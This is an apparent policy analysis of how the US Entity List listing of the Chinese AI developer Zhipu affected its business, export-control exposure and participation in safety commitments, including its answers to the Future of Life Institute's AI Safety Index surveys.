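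The Entity List restricts what Zhipu can buy but places few limits on what it can sell. BIS explains in its FAQs that the listing does not prohibit buying from a listed company or making bank transfers involving one, as long as no unlawful export is involved, though it advises caution in both cases. Zhipu could therefore continue to serve foreign customers and raise money. When it went public in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, it offered about 37.4 million shares and set aside 95% of them for the international offering, according to its prospectus.

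However, sales are a poor measure of the harm the listing was most likely to do. An export restriction makes equipment more expensive and harder to get, but a company can still grow quickly while paying more for computing or training smaller models than it would like. Demand for AI also rose sharply over the same period. The figures are consistent with Zhipu's forecast that the listing would have no material effect on its business, but Zhipu might have grown faster, or been less than six months behind the leading American developers, if it had been able to buy equipment freely.

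Chinese hardware gave Zhipu a partial way around the restrictions. According to OpenAI, by June 2025 Zhipu and Huawei were offering foreign governments a ready-made package of models and hardware, and Zhipu was using Huawei's Ascend AI processors in overseas projects. Huawei was itself on the Entity List, so the partnership already had to work around American controls and Zhipu's listing could hardly disrupt it. It is hard to tell whether the listing pushed Zhipu towards Huawei, because Washington had restricted all Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips well before January 2025, and customers who want a system free of American control might prefer Huawei anyway.

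Selling Huawei machines to customers also does not show that Zhipu can do without American chips for its own work. Training a frontier model requires thousands of processors to run together for weeks, which is much more demanding than running a finished model for one government. A published model can also run on hardware quite different from what it was trained on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on H200, B200 and B300 processors from the American company Nvidia, so the model is not tied to Huawei's chips.

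Zhipu may also have had a legal route to some American technology. About five weeks after the listing, it set up a wholly owned subsidiary, Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian Technology, with 450 million yuan ($63 million) of paid-in capital, according to corporate records found by Kharon. BIS had not listed the subsidiary, and under the rules at the time, a company's listing did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries. Kharon warned that such a subsidiary could acquire technology that its parent could not, but it did not report that this had happened, and the subsidiary may have had an ordinary commercial purpose. Buying restricted goods on Zhipu's behalf would probably be illegal, because BIS treats acting as a front for a listed company as a likely violation.

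BIS closed this gap in September 2025 with its rule on affiliates that are at least half-owned, then reopened it in November by suspending the rule. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends it again, the subsidiary will then come under the same restrictions as its parent.

### Safety conduct and removal from the list

The published decision was not based on safety. The committee did not count the Seoul signature in Zhipu's favour or cite any safety failing against it. BIS may have privately discussed Zhipu's safety record, but its stated reason for the listing would apply regardless of how careful a developer was.

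The test for removal also concerns Zhipu's military conduct and the risk it poses to American interests. A credible policy against military customers would be more relevant than testing models for help with biological weapons, but BIS has never specified what Zhipu did, so the company cannot easily know what to give up. Some of the risk may also be outside a company's control. According to BIS, an organisation can pose a significant risk because its government persistently refuses to let American officials check how exported goods are being used.

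A removal request must be in English and include supporting documents. BIS first reviews it internally, which can take more than 30 days, and the committee then has 30 days to consider it. The decision is final, and the restrictions stay in force in the meantime. Base last confirmed on 24 April 2026, 15 months after the listing, that Zhipu was on the Entity List.

There is one precedent for a more political route to removal. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, because this would make it easier for the United States and India to cooperate on energy. Estevez presented the removals as an example of the "incentives for working with the U.S." The committee can therefore consider wider foreign policy aims, and a future administration that wanted Chinese help on AI safety could argue for removing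 Zhipu on similar grounds. But India is a strategic partner of the United States, while China is its main rival, and the Defense Department alone could block a removal.

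## How a listing could change a company's willingness to join safety norms

Signing the Seoul commitments did not keep Zhipu off the Entity List, and better safety work would not get it removed. Any effect of the listing on its participation in safety norms must therefore be indirect. Managers might turn against Western-led institutions, look for foreign approval, run short of computing power, or find that foreign partners have stopped calling. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

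| Hypothesis | Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Managers see Western-led norms as part of American containment | The company renounces pledges or turns down foreign invitations soon after the listing | It keeps accepting foreign invitations |
| Substitution | Chinese norms offer similar benefits without the foreign ties | It neglects the Seoul commitments while doing more under the Chinese ones | It keeps up both, or neglects both |
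| Reputation-seeking | Foreign customers, investors or officials will reward visible safety work | It takes on costly new commitments and publicises them abroad | It passes up cheap chances to show its safety work |
| Lost resources | The listing leaves less money, staff or computing power, and managers cut safety work | Testing shrinks while the company goes on signing pledges | Testing keeps pace with new releases |
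| No effect | Pledges cost little, and managers decide about safety on other grounds | Its conduct follows the same path as before, and the same path as similar unlisted companies | Its conduct changes after the listing and theirs does not |
| Partner withdrawal | Foreign organisations avoid the company out of legal caution | Invitations dry up, but it accepts those it still gets | Foreigners keep inviting it and it refuses |

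Several of these could be true at once. For instance, a company that loses its foreign partners has more reason to turn to Chinese bodies. Economists have studied how blacklisting and sanctions affect Chinese companies' revenue, patents, suppliers and environmental records. The studies discussed here do not measure AI safety work, and some apply to it better than others.

### Withdrawal and substitution

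*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay by someone who works on those controls, presents the argument that companies will withdraw because a China antagonised by the United States will not take safety advice from the West. The essay accepts this only in part, arguing that the people who restrict exports are usually not the people who discuss safety. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and Concordia AI can build trust with Chinese developers who distrust the US government. The separation was greater in Zhipu's case, because Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul process. But managers in Beijing may not care much about the distinction, since both countries are American allies.

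Most of the evidence of resentment concerns governments. When American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in 2024, the American side sent technical experts and the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about chip controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that new restrictions on both sides could undermine the next round. Yet *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue in May 2026, after a two-year freeze. China's government evidently did not see export controls as a reason to refuse all contact. A company might behave differently, since it cannot use its attendance to bargain for concessions on chips.

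There is better economic evidence for substitution, in which blacklisted companies replace what they lose. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, found that Chinese firms formed ties with Chinese suppliers to make up for the American ones they lost. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers that the controls did not cover.

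Research partnerships are a closer parallel to safety cooperation than parts orders are. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) compared 182 listed firms from a patent database with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Listing cut patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality, and firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. On average, listed firms' patents then had fewer American inventors and more from advanced Asian economies, a group that includes Japan and South Korea. Firms with earlier American ties also worked more with Europeans.

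A company that loses its American contacts may look to third countries as well as to China. A Chinese developer that wanted to avoid Americans could find a process run by the British and South Korean governments attractive, the opposite of what the withdrawal hypothesis predicts.

Pledges also differ from suppliers because a company can sign as many as it likes. Zhipu signed the Chinese commitments before its listing, so its signature is not evidence of substitution. The launch of CnAISDA a few weeks after the listing is not evidence of it either. Singer and colleagues trace the idea for CnAISDA back to at least June 2024, when Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference supported creating a national safety institute. That September, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a planned Chinese network.

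### Reputation-seeking

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) describes removals from the Entity List as rare and often the result of clerical errors, so a company is unlikely to get off the list by improving its reputation. Reassuring foreign customers and investors is a more realistic aim, and there is some research on whether Chinese companies under pressure try to do that.

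ESG scores, which rate companies on their environmental, social and governance practices, are the nearest thing to a safety pledge that economists have measured, because much ESG work is voluntary and partly for show. Ahmed, Abweny and colleagues (2024), in *Financial sanctions and environmental, social, and governance (ESG) performance*, used 3,768 annual observations of Chinese non-financial firms from 2011 to 2022. During financial sanctions, foreign and family ownership was associated with more ESG activity and government ownership with less. They argue that a good record earns goodwill, which protects a company when something goes wrong, and that foreign and family owners want that protection more.

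Trade pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Navigating international competition with ESG* (2024) reports that rising American tariffs led Chinese exporters to strengthen their ESG work, apparently to make their products stand out. The increase was larger among state-owned firms, which seems hard to reconcile with Ahmed and colleagues' result for government ownership. Together, the two papers don't support a clear prediction for Zhipu, which has both state-backed and international investors.

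A listing also leaves a company's sales mostly unaffected, whereas a tariff makes its exports more expensive, so it has to win customers back. A listed company should therefore have a weaker motive to impress foreign buyers, and it is far from clear that customers choose a language model for its developer's safety framework.

Liu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Albertson and colleagues, found that after the United States listed some companies in a sector, ESG performance rose at their unlisted competitors. Albertson and colleagues do not explain why. If the competitors improved because they feared being listed next, then DeepSeek, which narrowly escaped listing, would have had more reason than Zhipu to cultivate a good reputation.

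### Lost resources

On average, listing does serious financial damage. Albertson and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE studied 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with usable accounts between 2012 and 2024. They used a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change at comparable unlisted firms from the change at listed ones over the same period, so that a general slump does not count as an effect of listing. Revenue fell by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. Solvency did not change significantly, but the sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, so it omits any that collapsed soon afterwards.

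Zhipu is far from this average, as its revenue kept growing fast after it was added to the Entity List. Most of the blacklisted customers in Crosignani and colleagues' data were in telecoms, transport and electronic equipment. A developer selling access to software in a booming market is in a different position from a manufacturer that cannot get a component. Albertson and colleagues also found no significant change in assets among computer and electronics firms, and suggest that state support may have cushioned some of them.

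Economists disagree about how listing affects firms' research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang et al., 2024) found that listing raised the R&D intensity of publicly traded manufacturers by 16.58% the following year, partly through government subsidies. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either R&D spending or intensity. Intensity is usually the ratio of research spending to revenue, so it can rise simply because revenue falls. Neither study shows how companies divide their research budgets, and a developer could spend a new subsidy entirely on replacing American chips.

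The effect of a listing on safety work depends on what managers cut first. Safety tests are a tempting target because they take processors and engineers away from training the next model. *Export control and earnings management* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that export controls led sanctioned Chinese firms to do more earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to present the desired profit, partly because of financial distress and weak internal controls. AI testing is not accounting, but the result suggests that a company under strain may keep up appearances while its internal discipline gets worse. Such a company would still appear to take part in safety commitments while implementing them less well.

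### Partner withdrawal

Crosignani and colleagues provide the best evidence that foreign companies avoid more Chinese companies than the law requires. They compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had been put on the Entity List or one of two related lists with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry whose customers had not. The affected suppliers had to stop restricted sales to the blacklisted customers, but they also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese customers and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. This is likely because they feared that a customer would pass the goods on to a blacklisted firm, and because they became more aware of political risk in general.

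A foreign university or testing organisation could easily reason the same way. It has less to gain from working with a Chinese developer than a chip supplier does, and it may not have a lawyer who knows export law. But a safety discussion may involve nothing that needs a licence, so its organisers have less to fear than a company shipping hardware. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that listing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. MLex had made a similar prediction about Zhipu's listing.

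A dispute over NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, shows one way Chinese institutions may respond to restrictions based on US sanctions. In March 2026 the organisers announced that they would refuse papers from any institution under US sanctions, as Baptista reported for Reuters. Until then they had excluded only institutions on a much narrower Treasury list. The China Association for Science and Technology, a large professional federation, responded that it would stop funding members' attendance and redirect the money to domestic conferences or "international conferences that respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics". The organisers reversed the policy the same day, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and apologised.

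In this case, legal caution came first, and withdrawal and substitution followed within days. The federation had been taking applications to fund trips to the conference even though hundreds of Chinese companies and universities were already on American trade blacklists. The exclusion, rather than the existing listings, set off the boycott. The episode involved a national federation and an academic conference, so it is weak evidence of how one company's managers would react, but it suggests that being shut out of a forum may provoke more anger than being on a trade list.

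Partner withdrawal is hard to detect because a company's absence from a summit looks the same whether it declined an invitation or never received one. To tell the difference, a researcher would need the invitation list or a case where the organisers turned down the company's request to take part.

### What else changed

Comparing Zhipu's conduct before and after its January 2025 listing would not show which changes the listing caused, because an unusual number of other things happened at about the same time.

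DeepSeek released R1 that month. According to Singer and colleagues, its chief executive soon met China's top leaders, who were pressing for faster adoption of AI and for self-sufficiency. Every Chinese developer then had a reason to release models faster, and if it cut testing to do so, the effect would look the same as if a listing had reduced its resources. A new US administration took office and emphasised AI's opportunities over its risks, which may have persuaded companies everywhere that safety pledges mattered less. Governments' interest in catastrophic risk had also faded by the Paris summit in February. If a Chinese developer published no safety framework in those weeks, it might have been angry with Washington, busy responding to R1, or confident that nobody in Paris would check.

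Later events, by contrast, gave Zhipu more means and reason to join safety norms. Its share sale in January 2026 raised money that could pay for safety work and brought in investors who might ask about it. In May, an agreement to restart US–China talks made contact with foreigners politically easier. An improvement in Zhipu's conduct during 2026 could therefore hide earlier harm from the listing, or make it falsely appear that the listing had made the company more careful.

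Comparing Zhipu with unlisted Chinese developers helps separate the listing's effect from the effects of R1, Paris and the change of administration, which affected all of them, but not from the effect of Zhipu's own share sale. The United States also does not pick companies at random, so a listed developer may have had closer ties to the Chinese state before it was listed. The listing may also have changed the unlisted companies. If they improved their safety work for fear of being next, Zhipu would look worse by comparison even if its own conduct had stayed the same. If American partners dropped every Chinese developer, the comparison would show no effect. The fear of being listed has probably varied over time as well. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) notes that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025.

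### Cheap acts and the no-effect hypothesis

The hypothesis that a listing has no effect needs only modest assumptions, since companies give up little by signing the pledges and Chinese developers have domestic reasons to do some safety work. It also predicts many of the same small gestures as the reputation-seeking hypothesis. A short calculation with Bayes' rule shows how little those gestures help distinguish the two.

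Suppose, purely for illustration, that reputation-seeking and no effect are the only two possibilities and are equally likely at the start. A foreign organisation then sends the company a safety survey. A company seeking a better reputation would answer with a probability of 90%, say, and a company unaffected by its listing with a probability of 75%, because filling in a form is easy and it used to do such things anyway. Bayes' rule says:

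odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the act under reputation-seeking ÷ probability under no effect)

The starting odds are 1 to 1, and 90% divided by 75% is 1.2. An answered survey moves the odds to 1.2 to 1, which raises the probability of reputation-seeking from 50% to about 55%. The table compares this with a larger sacrifice, delaying a release by a month so that foreign evaluators can test the model. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

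| Observation | Probability under reputation-seeking | Probability under no effect | Ratio | Reputation-seeking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the survey | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Ignores the survey | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| Delays the release | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Does not delay | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

With these numbers, ignoring the survey is more informative than answering it, because a company worried about its image would almost always take such an easy chance to improve it. The burdensome act is the most informative, because an unaffected company would rarely do it.

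Many low-effort acts could in principle add up to stronger evidence. Five answered surveys would bring the probability to about 71%, but only if the answers were independent. One employee with a standing instruction to reply to foreigners might have filled in all five, and then the fifth answer would add almost nothing to the first.

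## What the Entity List allows in safety work with a listed organisation

Most safety cooperation with Zhipu is legal without a licence. An American researcher can sign a pledge alongside the company, discuss published research with its staff, and download and test its open-weight models. The researcher would need a licence to send Zhipu a server or private test software, and sometimes to explain an unpublished method. Foreign organisations that avoid Zhipu more than the rules require may be acting out of caution, as the partner-withdrawal hypothesis predicts. Such caution has been documented in technical standards bodies and academic publishing, but there is much less evidence of it in AI safety.

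### What the export rules cover

US export rules apply to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export can be a shipment, an email or a conversation. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign national counts even if both people are in the United States. Companies can usually export software that is not on the government's control list to Chinese customers without a licence, but Zhipu's entry covers everything subject to the regulations, so they need one to send Zhipu even that software.

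Some information is outside the regulations altogether, and a listed organisation can receive it as freely as anyone else. Four exclusions matter for safety work:

- Information that is not technology, such as which executive can stop a release.
- Published material, meaning anything available to the public without limits on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, includes websites, open conferences, and manuscripts that authors send to reviewers in the hope of publication.
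- Fundamental research, meaning results of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. The researchers must intend to publish them and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons.
- Standards work, meaning the release of less sensitive software and technology while people develop or apply a technical standard that is public or soon will be.

| Activity with Zhipu | Does an American need a licence? | What could change the answer |
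|---|---|---|
| Signing a joint pledge | No | Handing over unpublished technical material with it |
| Attending a workshop | No | Explaining unpublished technology in a closed session |
| Discussing published research | No | Moving on to details that the researchers keep secret |
| Sharing unpublished evaluation methods | Sometimes | Whether the researchers intend to publish, or are working on a public standard |
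| Sending test software | Yes, if it is private | Posting it online for anyone to download |
| Providing computing power for safety tests | Yes for hardware, sometimes for remote access | Where the chips are, and how much computing power they supply |
| Downloading and testing open weights | No | Sending private software or a modified model back |

### Workshops and unpublished methods

According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a conference is open if any technically qualified member of the public may attend and people may take notes. An invitation-only safety dialogue does not meet that test, so its organisers have to rely on the other exclusions. This is usually easy because participants can discuss risk thresholds, company responsibilities or the reporting of accidents without revealing any technology. The risk comes when, for example, an American engineer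 describes an unpublished technique for training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Evaluation methods are harder to share. Suppose an American laboratory has written 500 questions to test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If its researchers intend to publish the questions and are free to do so, they can discuss them with Zhipu's engineers beforehand as fundamental research. But testers often have good reason to keep questions secret. The answers may be hazardous, and once a test is public, developers may train their models on it, deliberately or not, so that a good score means little.

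Keeping the questions secret weakens the laboratory's legal position. When researchers decide to restrict their results, any technology in them becomes subject to the regulations. The laboratory could still argue that its questions are not technology, because they don't explain how to develop or produce anything. That argument would be harder to make about a detailed answer key.

The standards exclusion offers a partial way around this. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that people drafting a public standard can exchange information that never appears in the final text. The exclusion also covers checking whether a product complies with a standard. If American and Chinese engineers were writing a public standard for testing biological risk, the Americans could probably share sample questions with Zhipu without publishing them. The Linux Foundation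 suggests recording the intention to publish the standard, for example in meeting minutes.

However, the exclusion mostly covers technology that is not on the government's control list or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. It may therefore not cover the material that safety testers most need to handle carefully, such as an answer key with controlled information about pathogens. The regulations also do not mention AI safety tests, so a lawyer would have to argue that a particular testing project counts as standards work.

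### Software, computing power and open weights

Test software is easiest to share if its developer has already released it publicly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, a testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute, in its 2025 work on frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers. Inspect is open source, so Zhipu can download it too. An American company that wanted to email Zhipu a private test program would need a licence, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial.

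A British organisation has more freedom with its own private software. The American rules generally do not apply to foreign software sent to China unless controlled American software makes up more than 25% of its value. The rules are stricter for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence than for Zhipu, because the Academy's entry carries footnote 4, which can extend them to foreign products made directly with certain American technology.

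Giving Zhipu processors for safety tests would require a licence, just as selling them would. Remote access is less clear, because the general definition of an export covers shipping or transmitting an item, or revealing technology, and an engineer in Beijing who logs in to an American server receives no hardware. But BIS's remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster, covers data centres in third countries that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A small grant for safety tests might fall outside that rule, though the donor would want legal advice first.

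Americans can also need a licence for some activities that don't involve transferring a product, such as supporting weapons of mass destruction programmes or certain military-intelligence users. BIS accused Zhipu of advancing military modernisation, which is a broader and vaguer charge, but a cautious lawyer might still ask whether a joint project could help a military user.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by downloading Zhipu's weights and running them on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The download sends nothing to Zhipu, so foreign testers can examine its models without an export licence or the company's cooperation. Running the models locally also keeps the test secret, whereas testing through Zhipu's website means sending the company every question.

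Telling Zhipu about a flaw is simple if the tester publishes the finding. A private warning is probably also safe if the tester intends to publish after giving Zhipu time to respond. If the flaw is too dangerous ever to publish, the tester has to decide whether the description counts as "technology" under the export rules. One commenter on the standards rules told BIS that warnings need to go both ways, because listed companies that are shut out may keep the security flaws they find to themselves.

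### Joining an industry body

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. The Entity List does not prohibit a listed company from joining such a body, paying its fees or attending its meetings, but it could limit what the American members tell the company.

In a July 2024 Federal Register notice on standards, BIS confirmed that material available only to paying members can still count as published if any interested member of the public could pay and join. The Frontier Model Forum selects its members from among developers of advanced models, so it could not rely on this rule for confidential papers. Its American members would have to check whether another exclusion applied before sending Zhipu an unpublished technical report.

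The forum could admit Zhipu and limit it to public projects, but standards organisations told BIS that similar arrangements would force them to reorganise their groups and monitor what members said to one another. The forum's members also compete with Zhipu and may not want it there. Zhipu's absence would therefore be weak evidence about the Entity List's effect or the company's willingness to cooperate.

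### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a better test of how a listing affects safety exchanges, because it was already organising them. It belongs to CnAISDA, and it hosted the June 2024 conference at which Chinese panellists supported the idea of a national safety institute. Singer and colleagues report that the panellists were responding to Max Tegmark, an American researcher who campaigns on AI risk. Nine months later the United States listed the academy, accusing it of building AI models and chips for defence.

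The academy said it was shocked and that the decision had no factual basis, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* reports that it also called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. Cheng reported that, to show how open its research was, the academy cited its release of about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and more than 600 million downloads of the models.

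This openness does not answer the military allegation, but it has a practical benefit, since American researchers can still study anything the academy publishes.

An AI Frontiers article calls the listing a particular stumbling block for exchanges between the United States and China. It acknowledges that the Entity List does not forbid non-commercial contact, but argues that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI and that a listing is "sure to have a chilling effect". The authors know the field well, and the paper behind the article drew on dozens of interviews. But the article gives no example of a cancelled visit or a refused invitation, so the chilling effect is better read as an informed prediction than as a finding.

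Later events give the prediction little support, though the evidence is thin. The academy remained in CnAISDA, which held well-attended panels with foreign experts in Shanghai in July 2025. The panels covered technical ways to verify compliance with agreements and the risks from AI agents. Foreign experts were evidently still willing to meet with a network that had a listed member. They may have been less willing to work with the academy itself. Comparing the foreign speakers at the academy's own conferences before and after March 2025 would be a better test of the prediction.

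### Caution in standards bodies and publishing

The best-known precedent involves the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a New York-based engineering society that publishes many scientific journals. In May 2019, about two weeks after the United States listed Huawei, news emerged that IEEE had barred the company's employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. Chinese researchers protested. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

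IEEE had reason to be nervous, because it had faced a similar dispute over different sanctions. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The reversal let IEEE's journals keep reviewing papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba. The 2019 restriction ended quickly because it was public and a large organisation asked the government for an answer. A small safety group that quietly decides not to invite a Chinese company may never ask the government, and outsiders would not know about the decision.

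Companies stayed cautious for much longer in standards bodies. Six days after listing Huawei, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies continue developing 5G standards alongside it. In June 2020 BIS replaced the licence with an exception that still covered only Huawei and its affiliates. Companies were unsure what they could say when other listed organisations were present, and BIS acknowledged in the 2024 notice that they had stopped sharing information there. Some standards bodies also came to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS widened the exception in September 2022, but one organisation still expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. BIS widened the exception again in July 2024.

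This is strong evidence, because the agency that runs the Entity List admitted that its own controls had discouraged lawful cooperation. But the agency relied partly on comments from industry, which had an interest in looser rules, and it received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version. Some of the companies also had good reason to be cautious, because the law was unclear and sharing unpublished technology with a listed competitor could have broken it. AI safety groups that want to exchange secret tests with Zhipu face much the same uncertainty today.

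The NeurIPS conference made a less excusable mistake in March 2026. The Transmitter reported that its handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covered more organisations than the conference had to exclude. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals", a Treasury category of people and organisations that Americans may not provide with services such as peer review. Being on the Entity List does not put a company in that category. The corrected page wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which suggests that conference organisers can easily confuse the lists.

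NeurIPS corrected the policy, which had been a legal mistake, after four days and apologised. But in April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count papers accepted by that year's conference as academic achievements. A Chinese scientist who had helped run paper reviews for the conference said that many colleagues would not submit work because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" in China and hurt their careers.

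Researchers in the United States describe a wider reluctance to deal with China. Ren Mengye of New York University, the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real" and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said that everyone tends to overreact to be safe. Neither was speaking specifically about AI safety or the Entity List. Scientists also blamed visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019. The decline began more than five years before the United States listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy, although the listings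 may have made it worse.

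## Zhipu's participation before and after the listing

Zhipu continued to take part in a Western safety initiative after the United States put it on the Entity List. Before the listing, it answered the survey for the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a scorecard on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It has answered the survey for all three editions since. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of this required an export licence or demanded much of Zhipu. It is good evidence that the company remained willing to engage with foreign safety groups, but weak evidence that it was making its models safer.

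### Chronology

| Date | Event | Cost to Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Signs the Seoul commitments | Little to sign, potentially a lot to keep |
| By 27 November 2024 | Answers the first AI Safety Index survey (85 questions) | Staff time and some disclosure |
| 24 December 2024 | Signs the Chinese commitments | Little |
| 16 January 2025 | US listing takes effect | |
| Between 28 May and 24 June 2025 | Answers the second survey (34 questions) | Staff time and some disclosure |
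| October 2025 | Zhang Peng signs the superintelligence statement | No money, but some commercial and political exposure |
| By 8 November 2025 | Answers the third survey | Staff time and some disclosure |
| Between 20 April and 3 June 2026 | Answers the fourth survey | Staff time and some disclosure |

This chronology includes no step, before or after the listing, as demanding as delaying a release or giving foreign testers an unreleased model. Zhipu's Seoul commitment would have become demanding only if the company had had to withhold a model. After the listing, Zhang's signature stands out because other company leaders were unwilling to sign.

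### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, especially AI. It published the first index on 11 December 2024, five weeks before the US added Zhipu to the Entity List.

The institute grades companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very powerful AI under control), governance, and information sharing. Its staff gather public evidence such as model documentation, research papers, benchmark scores and news reports. They also send each company a survey about practices that rarely become public and publish the answers.

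Outside experts, mostly academics, then use this evidence to give each company a letter grade in each area. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven reviewers worked from 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. An indicator is a single practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with a D worth 1 point and an F worth 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each area and then averages the six areas.

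Answering the survey has only a small direct effect on a company's grade. In 2024, a company that did not answer lost one grade step in one area. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts answering as one of ten indicators under information sharing. The overall grade mainly reflects implementation and disclosure, so the list of companies that replied is a better guide to participation than the grade.

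### Who answered the survey

Zhipu is the only company that answered the survey's questions in all four editions. In 2024 the only other company to answer them was Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. Zhipu was therefore more forthcoming than most of its Western rivals before the United States added it to the Entity List.

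The Future of Life Institute sent out its next survey four months after the listing. According to its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), only Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI replied. DeepSeek, which the institute was grading for the first time, did not.

Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies, including Zhipu, answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta did not. In 2026 Meta replied for the first time and xAI stopped replying. DeepSeek and Alibaba again did not reply, and neither did the French developer Mistral.

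Zhipu, which was on the Entity List, kept answering the survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not, never did. The listing should not be credited for this difference, because Zhipu was already answering before it was listed and the 2024 edition did not cover DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek may also have had less freedom to reply. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. An employee under that instruction might well leave a safety survey unanswered, even though it is not a media interview.

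### Zhipu's account of its own safety work

In its answers, Zhipu said it had some safety staff, emergency procedures and a rule about informing regulators. The institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true.

| Subject | July 2025 edition | December 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | 20 to 30, in three teams | 10 or more, in one team |
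| Outside testing before release | Yes, by testers it would not name | Yes, by CAICT | None commissioned |
| Outside evaluators' freedom to publish | Contradictory answers | Free to publish without approval after release | Not applicable |
| Written rule on notifying regulators of an unacceptable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live emergency drill in the past year | Not claimed | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for controlling human-level AI | Yes, but unpublished | Still working on one | Yes, but unpublished |

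Zhipu gave its most encouraging answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which credited the company with "a meaningful step toward external oversight" for letting evaluators publish freely. The only evaluator Zhipu named was CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Zhipu said CAICT had tested for "general safety issues", which may or may not have included whether its models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Freedom to publish is also a weaker safeguard if the evaluator answers to the government that regulates the company.

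Zhipu's July 2025 answers on testing were muddled. It said it had commissioned outside tests, but then wrote that it intended to share its model with certain organisations. It also ticked four publication arrangements, apparently allowing evaluators to publish without approval while also requiring a company review first. By 2026 it had not commissioned independent pre-release testing of its most capable public model for dangerous abilities.

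The staff numbers are hard to compare. The earlier figure of 20 to 30 covered Zhipu's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and much of it has little to do with safety. Zhipu declined to describe the teams' work. In 2026 it counted only a "Safety Center" that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's refusals. The apparent fall could be a real cut or a narrower definition, and the 2026 figure of "10 or more" has no upper limit.

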